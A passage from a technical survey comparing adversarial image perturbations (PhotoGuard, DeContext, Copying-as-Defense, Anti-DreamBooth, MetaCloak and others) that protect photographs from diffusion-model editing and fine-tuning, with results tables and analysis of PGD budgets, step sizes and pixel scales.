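|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | 0.325 | 0.301 | 58% | 67% | 8 |
| PhotoGuard's diffusion attack | 0.395 | 0.299 | 66% | 64% | 311 |
| AdvDM | 0.539 | 0.522 | 84% | 68% | 15 |
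| SPIN | 0.673 | 0.570 | 90% | 85% | 16 |

The diffusion attack is better than the encoder attack only when the owner guesses the instruction correctly. With new instructions, the two have almost the same LPIPS, and the encoder attack is 37 times as fast. SPIN also weakens when the instruction changes, but even then it changes the edits more than AdvDM does with the original instruction.

The failure rates are harder to interpret, because Gu and colleagues give no rate for clean pictures, and editors sometimes fail on those too. The encoder attack does not use an instruction, yet its failure rate rose from 58% to 67% with the new instructions while its LPIPS fell slightly. The new instructions may have been harder to carry out. The attacks can still be compared fairly, since all were tested with the same instructions. On InstructPix2Pix, SPIN's failure rates were 94% and 91%, and the best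 competing attack's were 91% and 85%.

Most of SPIN's strength comes from the single-step estimate. On Stable Diffusion 3, the cosine distance between the final latents of clean and perturbed edits was 0.06 for random noise, 0.28 with one estimate and 0.31 with four. Using four estimates helped more when the instruction was new, at least on InstructPix2Pix, where it raised LPIPS from 0.515 to 0.554. Eight estimates were not consistently better than four.

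### How a transformer editor divides its attention

In FLUX.1 Kontext, the photograph's reference tokens can influence the new picture only through attention. At 512 × 512 pixels, the model processes 512 text tokens, 1,024 canvas tokens for the picture it is generating, and 1,024 reference tokens. Every transformer block computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a canvas token, the block takes the inner product of that token's query with every key, which gives one score per token. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and scales them so that they add up to 1. The resulting weights determine how much each token's value contributes to the update. Adding up the weights by group gives

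text share + canvas share + reference share = 1

Suppose one canvas token gives 0.2 of its attention to the text, 0.5 to the canvas and 0.3 to the reference photograph. The perturbation changes the photograph's latent, and therefore the reference keys. If this lowers every reference score by 2, the reference share drops to 0.05, while the text share rises to 0.27 and the canvas share to 0.68. If it raises every reference score by 2, the reference share rises to 0.76, while the text share falls to 0.07 and the canvas share to 0.17. An attack that weakens the photograph's influence therefore strengthens the instruction's, unless the canvas gains all the attention the photograph loses.

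Kontext has 57 blocks. The first 19 are double-stream blocks, which have separate weights for text and image tokens but let them attend to each other. The other 38 are single-stream blocks, which process all the tokens with the same weights.

### Lowering attention to the reference

Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first extended the older attacks to Kontext by using PGD to raise its training loss. The edits came out slightly blurred and oddly lit, but the person was still recognisable. When they then manually removed the canvas tokens' attention to the reference during generation, the result depended only on the prompt.

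Their attack, DeContext, tries to do the same by changing the pixels. It lowers the reference share, averaged over canvas tokens, blocks and attention heads (the parallel attention computations within a block). Each iteration draws one of 60 editing instructions, fresh noise and a time step from the noisiest 2% of the process. Shen and colleagues chose these steps because the reference had the largest effect on the model's prediction there. At such high noise levels they can also use pure noise as the canvas, so the owner does not need an example of an edited picture.

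How well the attack protects a photograph depends heavily on which blocks it targets. Shen and colleagues measured the similarity between the face in the edit and the face in the photograph (lower is better). It was 0.13 when they attacked roughly the first 25 single-stream blocks, 0.20 for the last 25, and 0.52 for all the double-stream blocks.

They used a budget of 0.1, which is about 13/255 if their pixel values run from −1 to 1 and 26/255 if they run from 0 to 1. On photographs of 50 celebrities with the prompt "a photo of this person", the face similarity was 0.79 for clean photographs, 0.68 after raising the training loss and 0.12 after DeContext. Software still found a face in every DeContext edit, so the user typically gets a convincing picture of somebody else. On Step1X-Edit, another transformer editor, DeContext lowered the similarity from 0.62 to 0.13. Shen and colleagues also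 tested AdvDM and other older attacks, but on different models, so those scores are weak evidence of how the attacks would rank on Kontext.

The protection was weaker for some instructions. The similarity fell from 0.60 to 0.07 when the prompt asked for an angry expression, but only from 0.72 to 0.36 when it asked for the person to look at a mirror.

### Raising attention to the reference

In *Copying as Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) argue that owners should do the opposite and make the editor rely so heavily on the photograph that it reproduces the photograph. Ruiz and colleagues had already made a face editor return a photograph unedited, but they did so by optimising the editor's output directly.

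They object to DeContext because attention shares add up to 1, so a model that attends less to the photograph attends more to the text and the canvas, and can still use them to follow the instruction. They also point out that an average over the whole photograph can obscure how much attention a small face receives. Each reference token covers 16 × 16 pixels. In a close-up portrait, 944 of the 1,024 tokens belonged mainly to the person. In a full-body photograph, 322 did, and only 49 covered the face. The attack can therefore lower the average by suppressing attention to the background while the model can still use the face.

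To compare the two directions, they overrode the attention weights in Kontext, starting with the first double-stream block and then adding more. With the reference share set to 0, the model still produced plausible pictures that followed the instruction, while at 1 the output gradually turned into a copy of the photograph. When they used a plain black reference instead, a share of 1 gave a black picture and a share of 0 gave a new picture that followed the instruction. On ten full-body photographs, as they overrode more blocks, a score for how well the output matched the request stayed almost level at a share of 0 and fell at a share of 1.

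These interventions show what happens if the owner controls the attention completely. A perturbation can only influence it through the pixels. Copying-as-Defense therefore uses PGD to raise

−(1 − m)², averaged over canvas tokens, heads and the chosen blocks

where m is the reference share of one canvas token. Squaring the shortfall penalises uneven results. If two tokens have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the average share is 0.5 and the average penalty is 0.41. If both have 0.5, the average share is the same but the penalty is only 0.25. The attack thus puts most pressure on the canvas tokens that use the photograph least. It does not control which part of the photograph they use, so a canvas token could satisfy it by attending to the background.

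The owner does not have to guess an instruction either. The attack runs with an empty prompt, because a reference share near 1 leaves almost no attention for any text. On Kontext, it uses the first ten double-stream blocks, so the software can skip the other 47 blocks.

### Edit success on two editors

Abdel Magid and colleagues compared four attacks with a budget of 12/255 on Kontext and on FIBO Edit, another transformer editor. They used 30 synthetic full-body photographs and 20 real portraits, with 15 edits of each. A vision-language model counted an edit as successful only if it carried out the instruction, preserved the person's identity and the rest of the picture, and had no major flaws. Lower percentages in the table are better for the owner.

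| Attack | Kontext, full body | Kontext, portraits | FIBO Edit, full body | FIBO Edit, portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 82.0% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | 81.8% | 78.0% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Raising the training loss | 44.2% | 52.0% | 47.6% | 52.7% |
| DeContext | 24.9% | 21.0% | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Copying-as-Defense | 5.1% | 16.0% | 56.4% | 18.3% |

The encoder attack made almost no difference to edit success, but it lowered face similarity on Kontext's full-body edits from 0.78 to 0.57. It used PhotoGuard's grey target. The patterned targets that worked better on Stable Diffusion might also work better here, but Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test one.

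DeContext and Copying-as-Defense make edits fail in different ways. On Kontext's full-body edits, PickScore, which rates how well a picture matches a description of the requested edit, was 22.4 without protection, 22.3 after DeContext and 18.7 after Copying-as-Defense. Edits of images protected by DeContext still show what the user asked for, but many count as failures because the person has changed, which protects someone who fears impersonation. Copying-as-Defense prevents the requested scene from appearing.

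Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the output as often a lossy copy, however, and the face similarity scores suggest that the face is among the details lost. A faithful copy would score close to 1. After Copying-as-Defense, the similarity on Kontext was 0.27 for full-body photographs and 0.33 for portraits, lower than after any of the other attacks. This loss should matter little to the photograph's owner, because a user trying to edit the photograph already has the original and has no use for a blurred copy.

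### Does the direction or the location matter?

*Copying as Defense* tested its loss in both directions, using the same double-stream blocks, budget and number of iterations. Raising the reference share cut edit success on full-body photographs from 81.6% without protection to 5.1%, while lowering it left edit success at 80.7%.

But DeContext also lowers the reference share, and it reached 24.9% on the same photographs by attacking single-stream blocks. Shen and colleagues had already found that lowering attention in the double-stream blocks protects poorly, so the reversed loss tests suppression where it was known to work badly. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite research on FLUX.2, a later model, that may explain part of the pattern. In that model's early blocks, text tokens absorb information from the reference and carry it to the output, even if the reference plays no further part. Neither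 paper tests raising attention in the single-stream blocks, so the best place for copying is still an open question. Within the early blocks, attacking only the first was noticeably weaker than attacking the first five.

On FIBO Edit, Copying-as-Defense was clearly the best attack on portraits, but on full-body photographs it left 56.4% of edits successful, compared with 47.6% for raising the training loss. The failed edits often contained visible flaws instead of resembling the original photograph. Averaged over both editors and both sets of photographs, edit success was 24.0% after Copying-as-Defense and 43.0% after DeContext. The results for Copying-as-Defense ranged from 5% to 56%, so its average is a poor predictor of how it will do on another editor.

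Stopping after the early blocks also makes the attack faster. On Kontext, one iteration of Copying-as-Defense took 0.65 seconds, compared with 1.23 for DeContext, 1.25 for raising the training loss and 0.04 for the encoder attack. The gap in total time is smaller because Abdel Magid and colleagues ran their own attack for 1,000 iterations (10.8 minutes) and the others for 800 (16.4 minutes for DeContext). An owner could stop much sooner, since on full-body photographs Copying-as-Defense had overtaken the final results of the other attacks after 300 iterations, or a little over three minutes.

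## When the model will be fine-tuned on the image

An editor such as Kontext has the same weights when the photo's owner attacks it and when the user runs it. A user who fine-tunes a model changes its weights after the attack, by training it to lower the denoising loss on the perturbed photographs. If the attack raised that loss, training pushes it back down. The perturbation protects the subject only if the model still draws the subject badly after training.

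### The two-level problem

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, wrote this down as one optimisation problem inside another. The user has N perturbed photographs and looks for the weights that fit them best:

w*(δ) = the w that minimises L(x₁ + δ₁; w) + … + L(x_N + δ_N; w)

The owner chooses the perturbations to make the resulting model as bad as possible at reproducing the subject:

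minimise Q(w*(δ)), with every entry of every δᵢ between −ε and ε

Here Q measures how well the model's pictures reproduce the subject. Changing a pixel changes the training data, and therefore the final weights and every picture the model generates. DreamBooth adds a second term to the user's loss, but the owner's pixels do not affect that term.

An attack on frozen weights ignores how the user's fine-tuning will change them. The one-pixel example shows what can go wrong. Its noise predictor has a single weight, which is 0.5 before training. For a pixel value x, the weight with the lowest average loss is 0.6/(2.56x² + 0.36). The table shows the result if the user trains until the weight reaches that value.

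| Pixel the user trains on | Average loss on it before training | Weight after training | Average loss on the clean pixel after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (clean) | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.6400 |
| 0.53 (brightened) | 0.670 | 0.556 | 0.6419 |
| 0.47 (darkened) | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.6423 |

Against the frozen weight, the best attack brightens the pixel and raises the loss by 0.020. After training, the user's model has a loss on the clean pixel only 0.002 higher than it would have been without the attack, and still below the untrained model's 0.650. Darkening the pixel lowers the frozen loss but does slightly more harm after training. Optimizing the attack against the frozen weight therefore moves the pixel in the wrong direction, although the difference here is tiny.

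### Why nobody solves it exactly

To compute the exact gradient, the owner would have to trace the effect of δ through the whole training run. DreamBooth takes about 1,000 steps, and each starts from the weights produced by the previous one. According to *MetaCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023), the record of all those steps would not fit on most current machines. Hong and colleagues saved memory in their attack on inversion by storing only the latent after each step. The equivalent here would be to store every trained weight after each step, and full fine-tuning changes hundreds of millions of weights.

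Q also has no agreed formula. Le and colleagues count a defence as successful if the generated pictures are of awful quality, show no recognisable person or show the wrong person. As a substitute for Q, they propose raising the trained model's denoising loss on the clean photographs.

Their algorithm then makes another substitution and raises the loss on the perturbed photographs rather than the clean ones. This is necessary because the algorithm treats the weights as fixed during each pixel step, so the loss on a clean photograph does not depend on δ and its gradient with respect to δ is zero.

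This second substitution changes the problem. When training has converged, a tiny change in the weights hardly affects the loss on the training photographs. An owner who only wants the perturbed photographs to be hard to learn can therefore ignore the effect of δ on the weights, but an owner who wants the model to do badly on clean photographs can't. In the one-pixel example, even if the owner retrained the weight after every pixel step, they would still brighten the pixel to 0.53, because a brighter pixel has a higher loss at any fixed non-zero weight.

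### Anti-DreamBooth: a surrogate that trains along

The simpler of the two main methods in *Anti-DreamBooth* fine-tunes a surrogate once on clean photographs of the person, then runs PGD against it. The other alternates between training and attack:

1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy on a few clean reference photographs of the person.
2. Freeze the copy and run PGD to raise its denoising loss on the photographs that need protection.
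3. Discard the copy and fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photographs.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated surrogate and photographs.

The surrogate itself, like the user's model, trains only on perturbed photographs.

Le and colleagues tested both methods on 50 people from each of two face photo collections. They protected four photos per person with a budget of 0.05 on the −1 to 1 scale, or about 6/255, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth. They measured face similarity only in pictures where software found a face.

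| Method | VGGFace2: no face found | VGGFace2: face similarity | CelebA-HQ: no face found | CelebA-HQ: face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.68 |
| Surrogate trained once | 56% | 0.33 | 34% | 0.48 |
| Alternating training | 63% | 0.33 | 31% | 0.50 |

Both methods work, but alternating adds little. It was slightly better on VGGFace2 and slightly worse on CelebA-HQ, and it took five minutes instead of two. Both surrogates had been fine-tuned, so the comparison does not show what fine-tuning adds over the original weights.

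In a later test by Zheng and colleagues, with a budget of 4/255 and LoRA fine-tuning, face similarity was 0.69 for clean photographs and 0.71 after AdvDM, which raises the denoising loss of the original model. Anti-DreamBooth's alternating attack, which raises the same loss on a surrogate model trained alongside the perturbation, lowered the similarity to 0.48, and a third of the generated pictures had no detectable face.

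The owner also has to perturb nearly every photograph the user can find. When Le and colleagues replaced one of the four perturbed VGGFace2 photographs with a clean one, the face similarity rose from 0.33 to 0.43. It was 0.53 with two clean photographs and 0.61 with three, almost the same as without protection. Guessing the user's rare token correctly mattered much less, since the similarity was 0.30 when the user chose a token the owner hadn't guessed.

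### ACE and CAAT: cheaper ways to train the surrogate

ACE, whose loss pulls the noise prediction towards a target latent, does not use the copy trained on clean photographs. Each round fine-tunes the surrogate with LoRA on the current perturbed photographs, then runs PGD on the photographs against the updated surrogate. The next round starts from that surrogate and the newly perturbed photographs.

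Training the surrogate adds very little to the running time. When Zheng and colleagues protected 20 photographs, training took 21 of the 1,410 seconds. The software trains one surrogate for the whole set but runs PGD on each photograph separately.

*Perturbing Attention Gives You More Bang for the Buck* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAAT, a method that combines training and attack in a single step. CAAT trains only the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn the prompt's vectors into keys and values. These make up a small part of the model but change a great deal during fine-tuning. Each iteration computes the denoising loss once and backpropagates it to both the matrices and the pixels, so 250 iterations need 250 backward passes instead of 500. The matrices then take an ordinary training step, which lowers the loss, while the pixels take a PGD step, which raises it. Xu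 and colleagues also tried alternating ten training steps with ten attack steps, but the results were too similar to rank the two approaches.

The CAAT paper reports that CAAT beats Anti-DreamBooth in half the time, but it compares them at their default perturbation budgets, which were 0.1 for CAAT and 0.05 for Anti-DreamBooth. In its DreamBooth test on ten people, the FID between the generated and the clean pictures was 179 without protection, 307 after Anti-DreamBooth and 371 after CAAT. With its budget cut to 0.05, CAAT reached only 251. At that budget it also did worse than Anti-DreamBooth on textual inversion (302 against 378) and roughly tied with it on SVDiff, another fine-tuning method. CAAT did better only on Custom Diffusion (225 against 207), which trains the cross-attention layers and so nearly matches the training that CAAT simulates.

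In a follow-up, *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) train even less of the surrogate. They update only the middle block of the U-Net, or only the key and value matrices inside that block. They report that the second version gives better protection, although it trains about 0.05% as many parameters as the first. A surrogate may therefore be useful even if it doesn't closely imitate the user's training.

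### MetaCloak: several surrogates and random processing

Liu and colleagues object to the first step of Anti-DreamBooth's loop. The user has no clean photographs to train on, so training the copy on them takes it away from the path that the user's model will follow. MetaCloak replaces that step with a look-ahead:

1. Copy the surrogate and train the copy for K steps on the current perturbed photographs, with random transformations such as filtering or cropping.
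2. Take a signed step on the pixels that raises the copy's denoising loss on transformed versions of the photographs.
3. Train the surrogate itself for a few steps on the updated photographs, and repeat.

The look-ahead tests each perturbation on a model that has begun to learn from it. The transformations simulate a user who suspects a perturbation and processes the photographs before training.

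A perturbation optimized against a single surrogate can overfit to that surrogate's training run. MetaCloak therefore keeps a pool of surrogates at different stages of training and looks for a perturbation that works on all of them. This adds a lot of computation because it has to train every surrogate in the pool.

### A comparison after LoRA fine-tuning

Park and colleagues compared these methods on 20 people from CelebA-HQ and 20 artists from WikiArt, with four images each. The rest of the setup was the same as in their comparison of losses. The budget was 12/255, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was both the surrogate and the model they fine-tuned, using 300 steps of LoRA. Lower identity and style scores mean better protection.

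| Method | Training during the attack | Identity score | Style score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 0.443 | 0.379 | – |
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | None | 0.151 | 0.254 | 4.3 |
| Mist | None | 0.152 | 0.263 | 11 |
| ACE | LoRA | 0.185 | 0.329 | 34 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | U-Net and text encoder | 0.311 | 0.324 | 92 |
| MetaCloak | Pool of surrogates | 0.331 | 0.330 | 1,667 |
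| AdvDM | None | 0.345 | 0.359 | 11 |
| CAAT | Cross-attention matrices | 0.346 | 0.351 | 30 |

The times for ACE, Anti-DreamBooth, MetaCloak and CAAT count all the time spent preparing a surrogate towards a single image. If that time is divided among four photographs, Anti-DreamBooth takes about 47 seconds per image and MetaCloak about 14 minutes. PhotoGuard is still far quicker than either and protects the faces about twice as well.

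The loss explains the identity scores much better than the amount of training does. AdvDM, CAAT, MetaCloak and Anti-DreamBooth raise the denoising loss without a target and score between 0.311 and 0.346. MetaCloak takes nearly half an hour per image and does only slightly better than AdvDM, which never trains its surrogate. PhotoGuard, Mist and ACE use a target picture and score between 0.151 and 0.185. This fits the hypothesis that errors with a common direction do more damage after fine-tuning.

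Training the surrogate can still improve a given loss, as it did for ACE, but that gain was much smaller than the gap between the two groups of losses.

The target cannot be the whole explanation, because on paintings ACE does no better than Anti-DreamBooth, while PhotoGuard and Mist still do better than both. This is probably because PhotoGuard and Mist attack the encoder directly, and fine-tuning does not change the encoder. The user's LoRA changes the noise predictor, so the distance between a perturbed photograph's latent and the target latent is the same after 300 training steps as before, and the noise predictor learns from displaced latents throughout. The encoder loss avoids much of the two-level problem because it does not depend on the weights that the user trains. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their PhotoGuard attack also had the advantage of a loss without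 random noise draws, which could have pushed its 100 steps in conflicting directions.

### How far the ranking holds

The methods rank differently in other tests. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, PhotoGuard's encoder attack gave no protection against identity theft. Face similarity was 0.72 after the attack and 0.69 for clean photographs, while Anti-DreamBooth lowered it to 0.48.

Several differences could explain this. Zheng and colleagues used a budget of 4/255, trained on 20 photographs of each person instead of four, and ran PhotoGuard with its own default settings. Park and colleagues ran it in a different code library with that library's default target image, which they also used for Mist and ACE. Liang and Wu found large differences between targets, so the score of 0.151 may not apply to PhotoGuard with a plain grey target. Nobody has varied the budget, the number of photographs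 and the target separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

The ranking of ACE and CAAT also reverses. In tests by Xu, Kamath and colleagues at 4/255, face similarity after LoRA fine-tuning was 0.61 with ACE and 0.55 with CAAT, compared with 0.69 for clean photographs. AdvDM raised the similarity to 0.76.

The setup in the newest comparison may also put the methods that need more computation at a disadvantage. Anti-DreamBooth trains its surrogate's U-Net and text encoder, but the user in this test trained a LoRA and left the text encoder frozen. The method can still work despite that mismatch, since Le and colleagues cut face similarity from 0.52 to 0.23 in their own LoRA test. Park and colleagues ran the older methods with their official settings and changed only the budget and the surrogate, although some of those settings came from work on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The user in the main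 test also did not process the photographs before training, so MetaCloak's random transformations could not help. In a separate test with light processing, MetaCloak kept more of its protection than the other older methods did.

In Park and colleagues' comparison, PhotoGuard, a competitor's method from 2023, beat the newer methods. Their interest in promoting their own method does not explain that result. The comparison is good evidence that an owner should try a targeted encoder attack before training a surrogate, but weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the methods, especially at small budgets.

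### Replacing PGD with a trained generator

All of the methods in the table optimise every photograph from scratch. Park and colleagues instead used their projection loss to train a small diffusion model, a U-Net with 36 million parameters that they call the protective diffusion model (PDM). It starts from noise, as an image generator does, but over 50 denoising steps it produces a perturbation for a given photograph.

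Training has two stages. For the first, the team ran PGD with the target residual projection loss on 10,000 images, half faces and half paintings, none showing people or by artists in the test. The generator then learned to reproduce the resulting perturbations. The team varied the PGD runs from 50 to 250 steps and the step size from 0.5/255 to 2/255, because fixed settings would have produced nearly the same solution for each image every time, leaving the generator no range of perturbations to learn from.

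Imitation alone left the generator well short of PGD. In the second stage, the software therefore optimises the loss directly:

1. Generate a perturbation for a training image, clip it to the budget and add it to the image.
2. Apply JPEG compression, resizing, random noise or no change, chosen at random.
3. Compute the projection loss with frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5.
4. Backpropagate the loss to the generator's weights and update them.

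As in PGD, the gradient passes from the surrogate to the pixels, but it then continues into the generator. Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps would need too much memory, so the software picks two of them in each iteration and treats the others as fixed. Neither stage fine-tunes the surrogate, so the method with the best scores in this comparison never simulates the user's training.

The finished generator takes 1.04 seconds per image and needs no surrogate. Its identity score was 0.061 and its style score 0.156, both much better than those of any method in the table. With five denoising steps instead of 50, it took 0.16 seconds and still beat all the older methods. RID, an earlier generator that produces its perturbation in a single pass, took 0.26 seconds and had an identity score of 0.362.

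The generator is about as strong as the PGD attack it learned from, which takes 10.4 seconds for 100 steps. On the ten people in the smaller tests, the identity score was 0.070 for the generator and 0.069 for PGD. On ten artists, the generator had a slightly better style score (0.145 against 0.157). PGD has a small advantage when the comparison accounts for how visible the perturbation is.

The generator is faster than PGD but less flexible. An owner who runs PGD can switch to another surrogate, loss or target for the next photograph. The generator learned from one surrogate and one target picture, at one budget and one resolution. An owner can scale its perturbations down, but changing the surrogate would mean training it again, which took about 34 hours on a single graphics card. The generator saves about nine seconds per image, so it has to protect some 13,000 images to make up for that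 time. It makes sense for a company that protects photographs for many people, or for an owner who can download a generator someone else has trained.

The generator also has to produce a perturbation specific to each image. When the team optimised a single perturbation in advance and added it to every image, the similarity of the detected faces to the real person was 0.222, compared with 0.118 for the generator. The style score was 0.356, not far below the 0.414 for unprotected paintings.

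## Setting the budget, the step size and the number of steps

An owner who runs PGD has to choose the budget ε, the step size α and the number of steps N. In published attacks, researchers often borrow these values or set them by judgement. Liang and colleagues took AdvDM's values from earlier research on adversarial examples, and Salman and colleagues gave PhotoGuard a budget that they considered large enough to disturb the image but too small for people to notice. The table lists five attacks, with ε and α on the 0 to 1 scale, though the scale in the last row is uncertain.

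| Attack | ε | α | N | Steps to reach the limit (ε/α) | Nα/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 16/255 | 2/255 | 200 | 8 | 25 |
| AdvDM | 8/255 | 1/255 | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| SPIN | 8/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Copying-as-Defense | 12/255 | 0.64/255 | 1,000 | 19 | 53 |
| Target residual projection (TRP) | 12/255 | 1/255 | 100 | 12 | 8.3 |

Abdel Magid and colleagues give the step size of Copying-as-Defense as 0.005 on a −1 to 1 scale, which is 0.0025, or 0.64/255, on the 0 to 1 scale.

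The last column divides the total distance that N steps can cover by the budget. If the ratio is below 1, a pixel value that starts at δ = 0 can never reach its limit, so part of the budget goes unused. At exactly 1, it reaches the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. At 3 or more, it can reach one limit and then cross to the other, which matters because the gradient's sign can change as the rest of the image changes. SPIN takes 20 steps and would need 24 to allow this. Mądry and colleagues' seven-step attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a budget of 8/255, would need steps larger than 1/255 to reach the limit at all.

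A high ratio does not make an attack strong. Park and colleagues compared protections against fine-tuning, and the ratio was about 32 for Anti-DreamBooth, 27 for CAAT and 17 for PhotoGuard, Mist and AdvDM. TRP had the lowest ratio of the group but gave by far the best protection. The ratio is most useful for spotting an attack that stopped too early, or a step size and budget expressed on different scales.

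### Noisy gradients

When the loss depends on random noise, some steps move a pixel value the wrong way, so after N steps it has moved less than Nα. If a fraction p of the steps have the right sign, each step brings the value (2p − 1)α closer to the better limit on average. AdvDM uses an ε/α of 8, so the value needs 8 steps to reach that limit if every sign is right, about 18 if 72% are right (as in the one-pixel example), 40 if 60% are right and 80 if 55% are right. AdvDM's 40 steps are therefore enough for pixel values with a fairly clear gradient but too few for those whose gradient is mostly noise.

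Running the attack for longer does not remove the noise completely. Once a pixel's value reaches its limit, a wrong sign moves it back by α. With 60% of the signs right, it averages about two steps short of the limit over a long run, which is a quarter of the budget when ε/α is 8. With steps a tenth as large, the same two-step gap would be only 2.5% of the budget, but the value would need ten times as many steps to reach the limit.

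A decaying step size combines the advantages of both, because the attack covers most of the distance with large steps and then settles with small ones. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran PhotoGuard against FLUX.1 Kontext with a step size that fell linearly from α to α/100 over 800 steps. The total distance is then the sum of the step sizes, so the ratio is about 21, compared with 42 for a fixed step size of α. Decay can help even though PhotoGuard's encoder loss has no random draws. The best value for some pixels lies inside the budget, and with a fixed step size those pixels keep jumping back and forth across that value.

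An owner can also reduce the noise in the gradient. SPIN does this by reusing the same noise draws, which may be why 20 steps are enough. The perturbation could end up working only for those draws, so Gu and colleagues tested it with random seeds that the attack had not used.

### Where the search starts

SPIN, TRP and the original AdvDM start from the clean image. The untargeted encoder attack needs a random start because its gradient is zero at δ = 0. For other losses, a random start is a way to try a different path through the ℓ∞ ball.

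A random start also adds visible noise before the attack's first step. If the starting values are spread evenly between −ε and ε, their root-mean-square (RMS) size is 58% of the budget. A long run replaces this noise with useful changes, but a short run leaves some of it in the image.

Park and colleagues started PGD from a perturbation made by their trained generator, and the PGD steps changed the protection very little. The generator's perturbation already protected better than 25 steps of PGD from the clean image.

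### What AdvDM's tests show

In 2023, Liang and colleagues also varied AdvDM's budget, again using textual inversion on 100 aeroplane photographs from LSUN. They measured FID, which rises as the attack gets stronger, and precision, which falls. They say they changed only the budget, so the ratio in the second column assumes 40 steps of 1/255 throughout.

| Budget | Nα/ε | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
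| Clean | – | 54.0 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 20 | 54.5 | 0.295 |
| 4/255 | 10 | 116.8 | 0.090 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 186.1 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 2.5 | 217.1 | 0.015 |
| 32/255 | 1.25 | 240.3 | 0.001 |

At 2/255, precision fell and FID rose by 0.5. Another of their tests on 100 clean aeroplane photographs gave an FID of 55.2 and a precision of 0.547, which roughly indicates how much the scores vary between runs. The rise in FID is well within that variation, but the fall in precision is more than three times the difference between the two clean results. The perturbation therefore probably has some effect at 2/255, though FID does not detect it. The projection loss also gave almost no protection at the smallest budget Park and colleagues tried.

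The largest gains come between 2/255 and 8/255. After that, doubling the budget to 16/255 adds 31 points of FID, and doubling it again to 32/255 adds 23. This looks like saturation, but the number of steps may also be limiting the attack. At 32/255, a pixel value can end at its limit only if at least 36 of its 40 steps go in the same direction, which is unlikely with a noisy gradient. So Liang and colleagues did not really test what AdvDM can do with a budget of 32/255. A fair test would increase α or N along with ε.

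SPIN's results raise the same problem. Gu and colleagues chose a budget of 8/255 because they found that larger budgets made the input look worse but did little more damage to the edits. They kept the optimisation settings fixed as they changed the budget. If those settings included 20 steps of 1/255, no pixel value could move by more than 20/255, however large the budget was.

Copying-as-Defense is a better test of the budget alone, because its 1,000 steps give a ratio of at least 40 at every budget from 4/255 to 16/255. When Kontext edited full-body photographs, the method already brought edit success close to zero at 8/255, while more than half of the edits still succeeded on photographs protected by DeContext or by raising the training loss.

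Liang and colleagues also varied the number of AdvDM's steps, with the budget fixed at 8/255.

| Steps | Nα/ε | FID | Precision | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 122.9 | 0.050 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 5 | 186.1 | 0.037 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 211.9 | 0.011 | 166.6 |

Ten steps raise FID about half as much as 40 do. Going from 40 to 1,000 steps raises it by another 26 points but takes 26 times as long, so Liang and colleagues chose 40.

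An owner with one important picture might prefer more steps to a larger budget. With a budget of 8/255, 1,000 steps gave an FID of 212 and a precision of 0.011. With a budget of 16/255, 40 steps gave an FID of 217 and a precision of 0.015. The longer run therefore gives about the same protection with half the maximum change to any pixel, but it takes nearly three minutes of computing time. It probably also uses more of its budget, so its perturbation may be more than half as visible.

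### The factor of two

Many diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, and a change of 12/255 on that scale is 6/255 on the 0 to 1 scale. An owner who copies "12/255" from a paper into code that uses the other scale will get half or twice the intended budget.

If ε and α are both on the wrong scale, Nα/ε does not change, so it can't be used to detect the mistake. If only one of them is wrong, the ratio changes by a factor of two. For Copying-as-Defense, using the step size of 0.005 and the budget of 12/255 without converting them to the same scale would give a ratio of 106 instead of 53.

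A paper's image-quality scores often show which scale it used. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close the perturbed image is to the original, in decibels (dB). For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

PSNR = −20·log₁₀(r)

where r is the RMS size of the perturbation. No entry of δ can be larger than ε, so r cannot be larger than ε either. The PSNR is lowest when every pixel value sits at its limit. That minimum is 26.5 dB for a budget of 12/255 and 32.6 dB for 6/255. A PSNR of 29 dB therefore rules out a budget of 6/255. A PSNR of 34 dB rules out neither, because an attack can leave part of its budget unused.

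### Checking two papers from 2026

*Copying as Defense*, from October 2026, gives a budget of 12/255. Its problem statement defines images on the 0 to 1 scale, but its appendix converts them to −1 to 1 before the attack and uses the same symbol ε in the update. If ε applied to the converted images, the budget would be only 6/255 on the 0 to 1 scale. The PSNR for the four attacks on two editors ranges from 28.7 to 30.2 dB, which is too low for 6/255, so the budget must be 12/255 on the 0 to 1 scale, as the problem statement implies.

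This conclusion depends on the PSNR being computed with the correct pixel range. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 but the software uses a range of 1 instead of 2, the reported PSNR is 6 dB too low. Nothing in the paper suggests this mistake, but an owner who repeats the check should rule it out.

Park and colleagues' November 2026 paper also gives a budget of 12/255. Its appendix gives the older attacks' step sizes on the −1 to 1 scale but does not specify the budget's scale. The PSNR ranges from 33.2 to 35.6 dB, which is consistent with either scale.

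PhotoGuard's encoder attack allows a more sensitive comparison because three papers ran it and reported its PSNR. The table shows the RMS perturbation calculated from each PSNR alongside the quoted budget.

| Test | Quoted budget | PSNR | RMS perturbation | Share of quoted budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 | 8/255 | 31.7 dB | 6.6/255 | 83% |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues, Kontext portraits | 12/255 | 29.0 dB | 9.0/255 | 75% |
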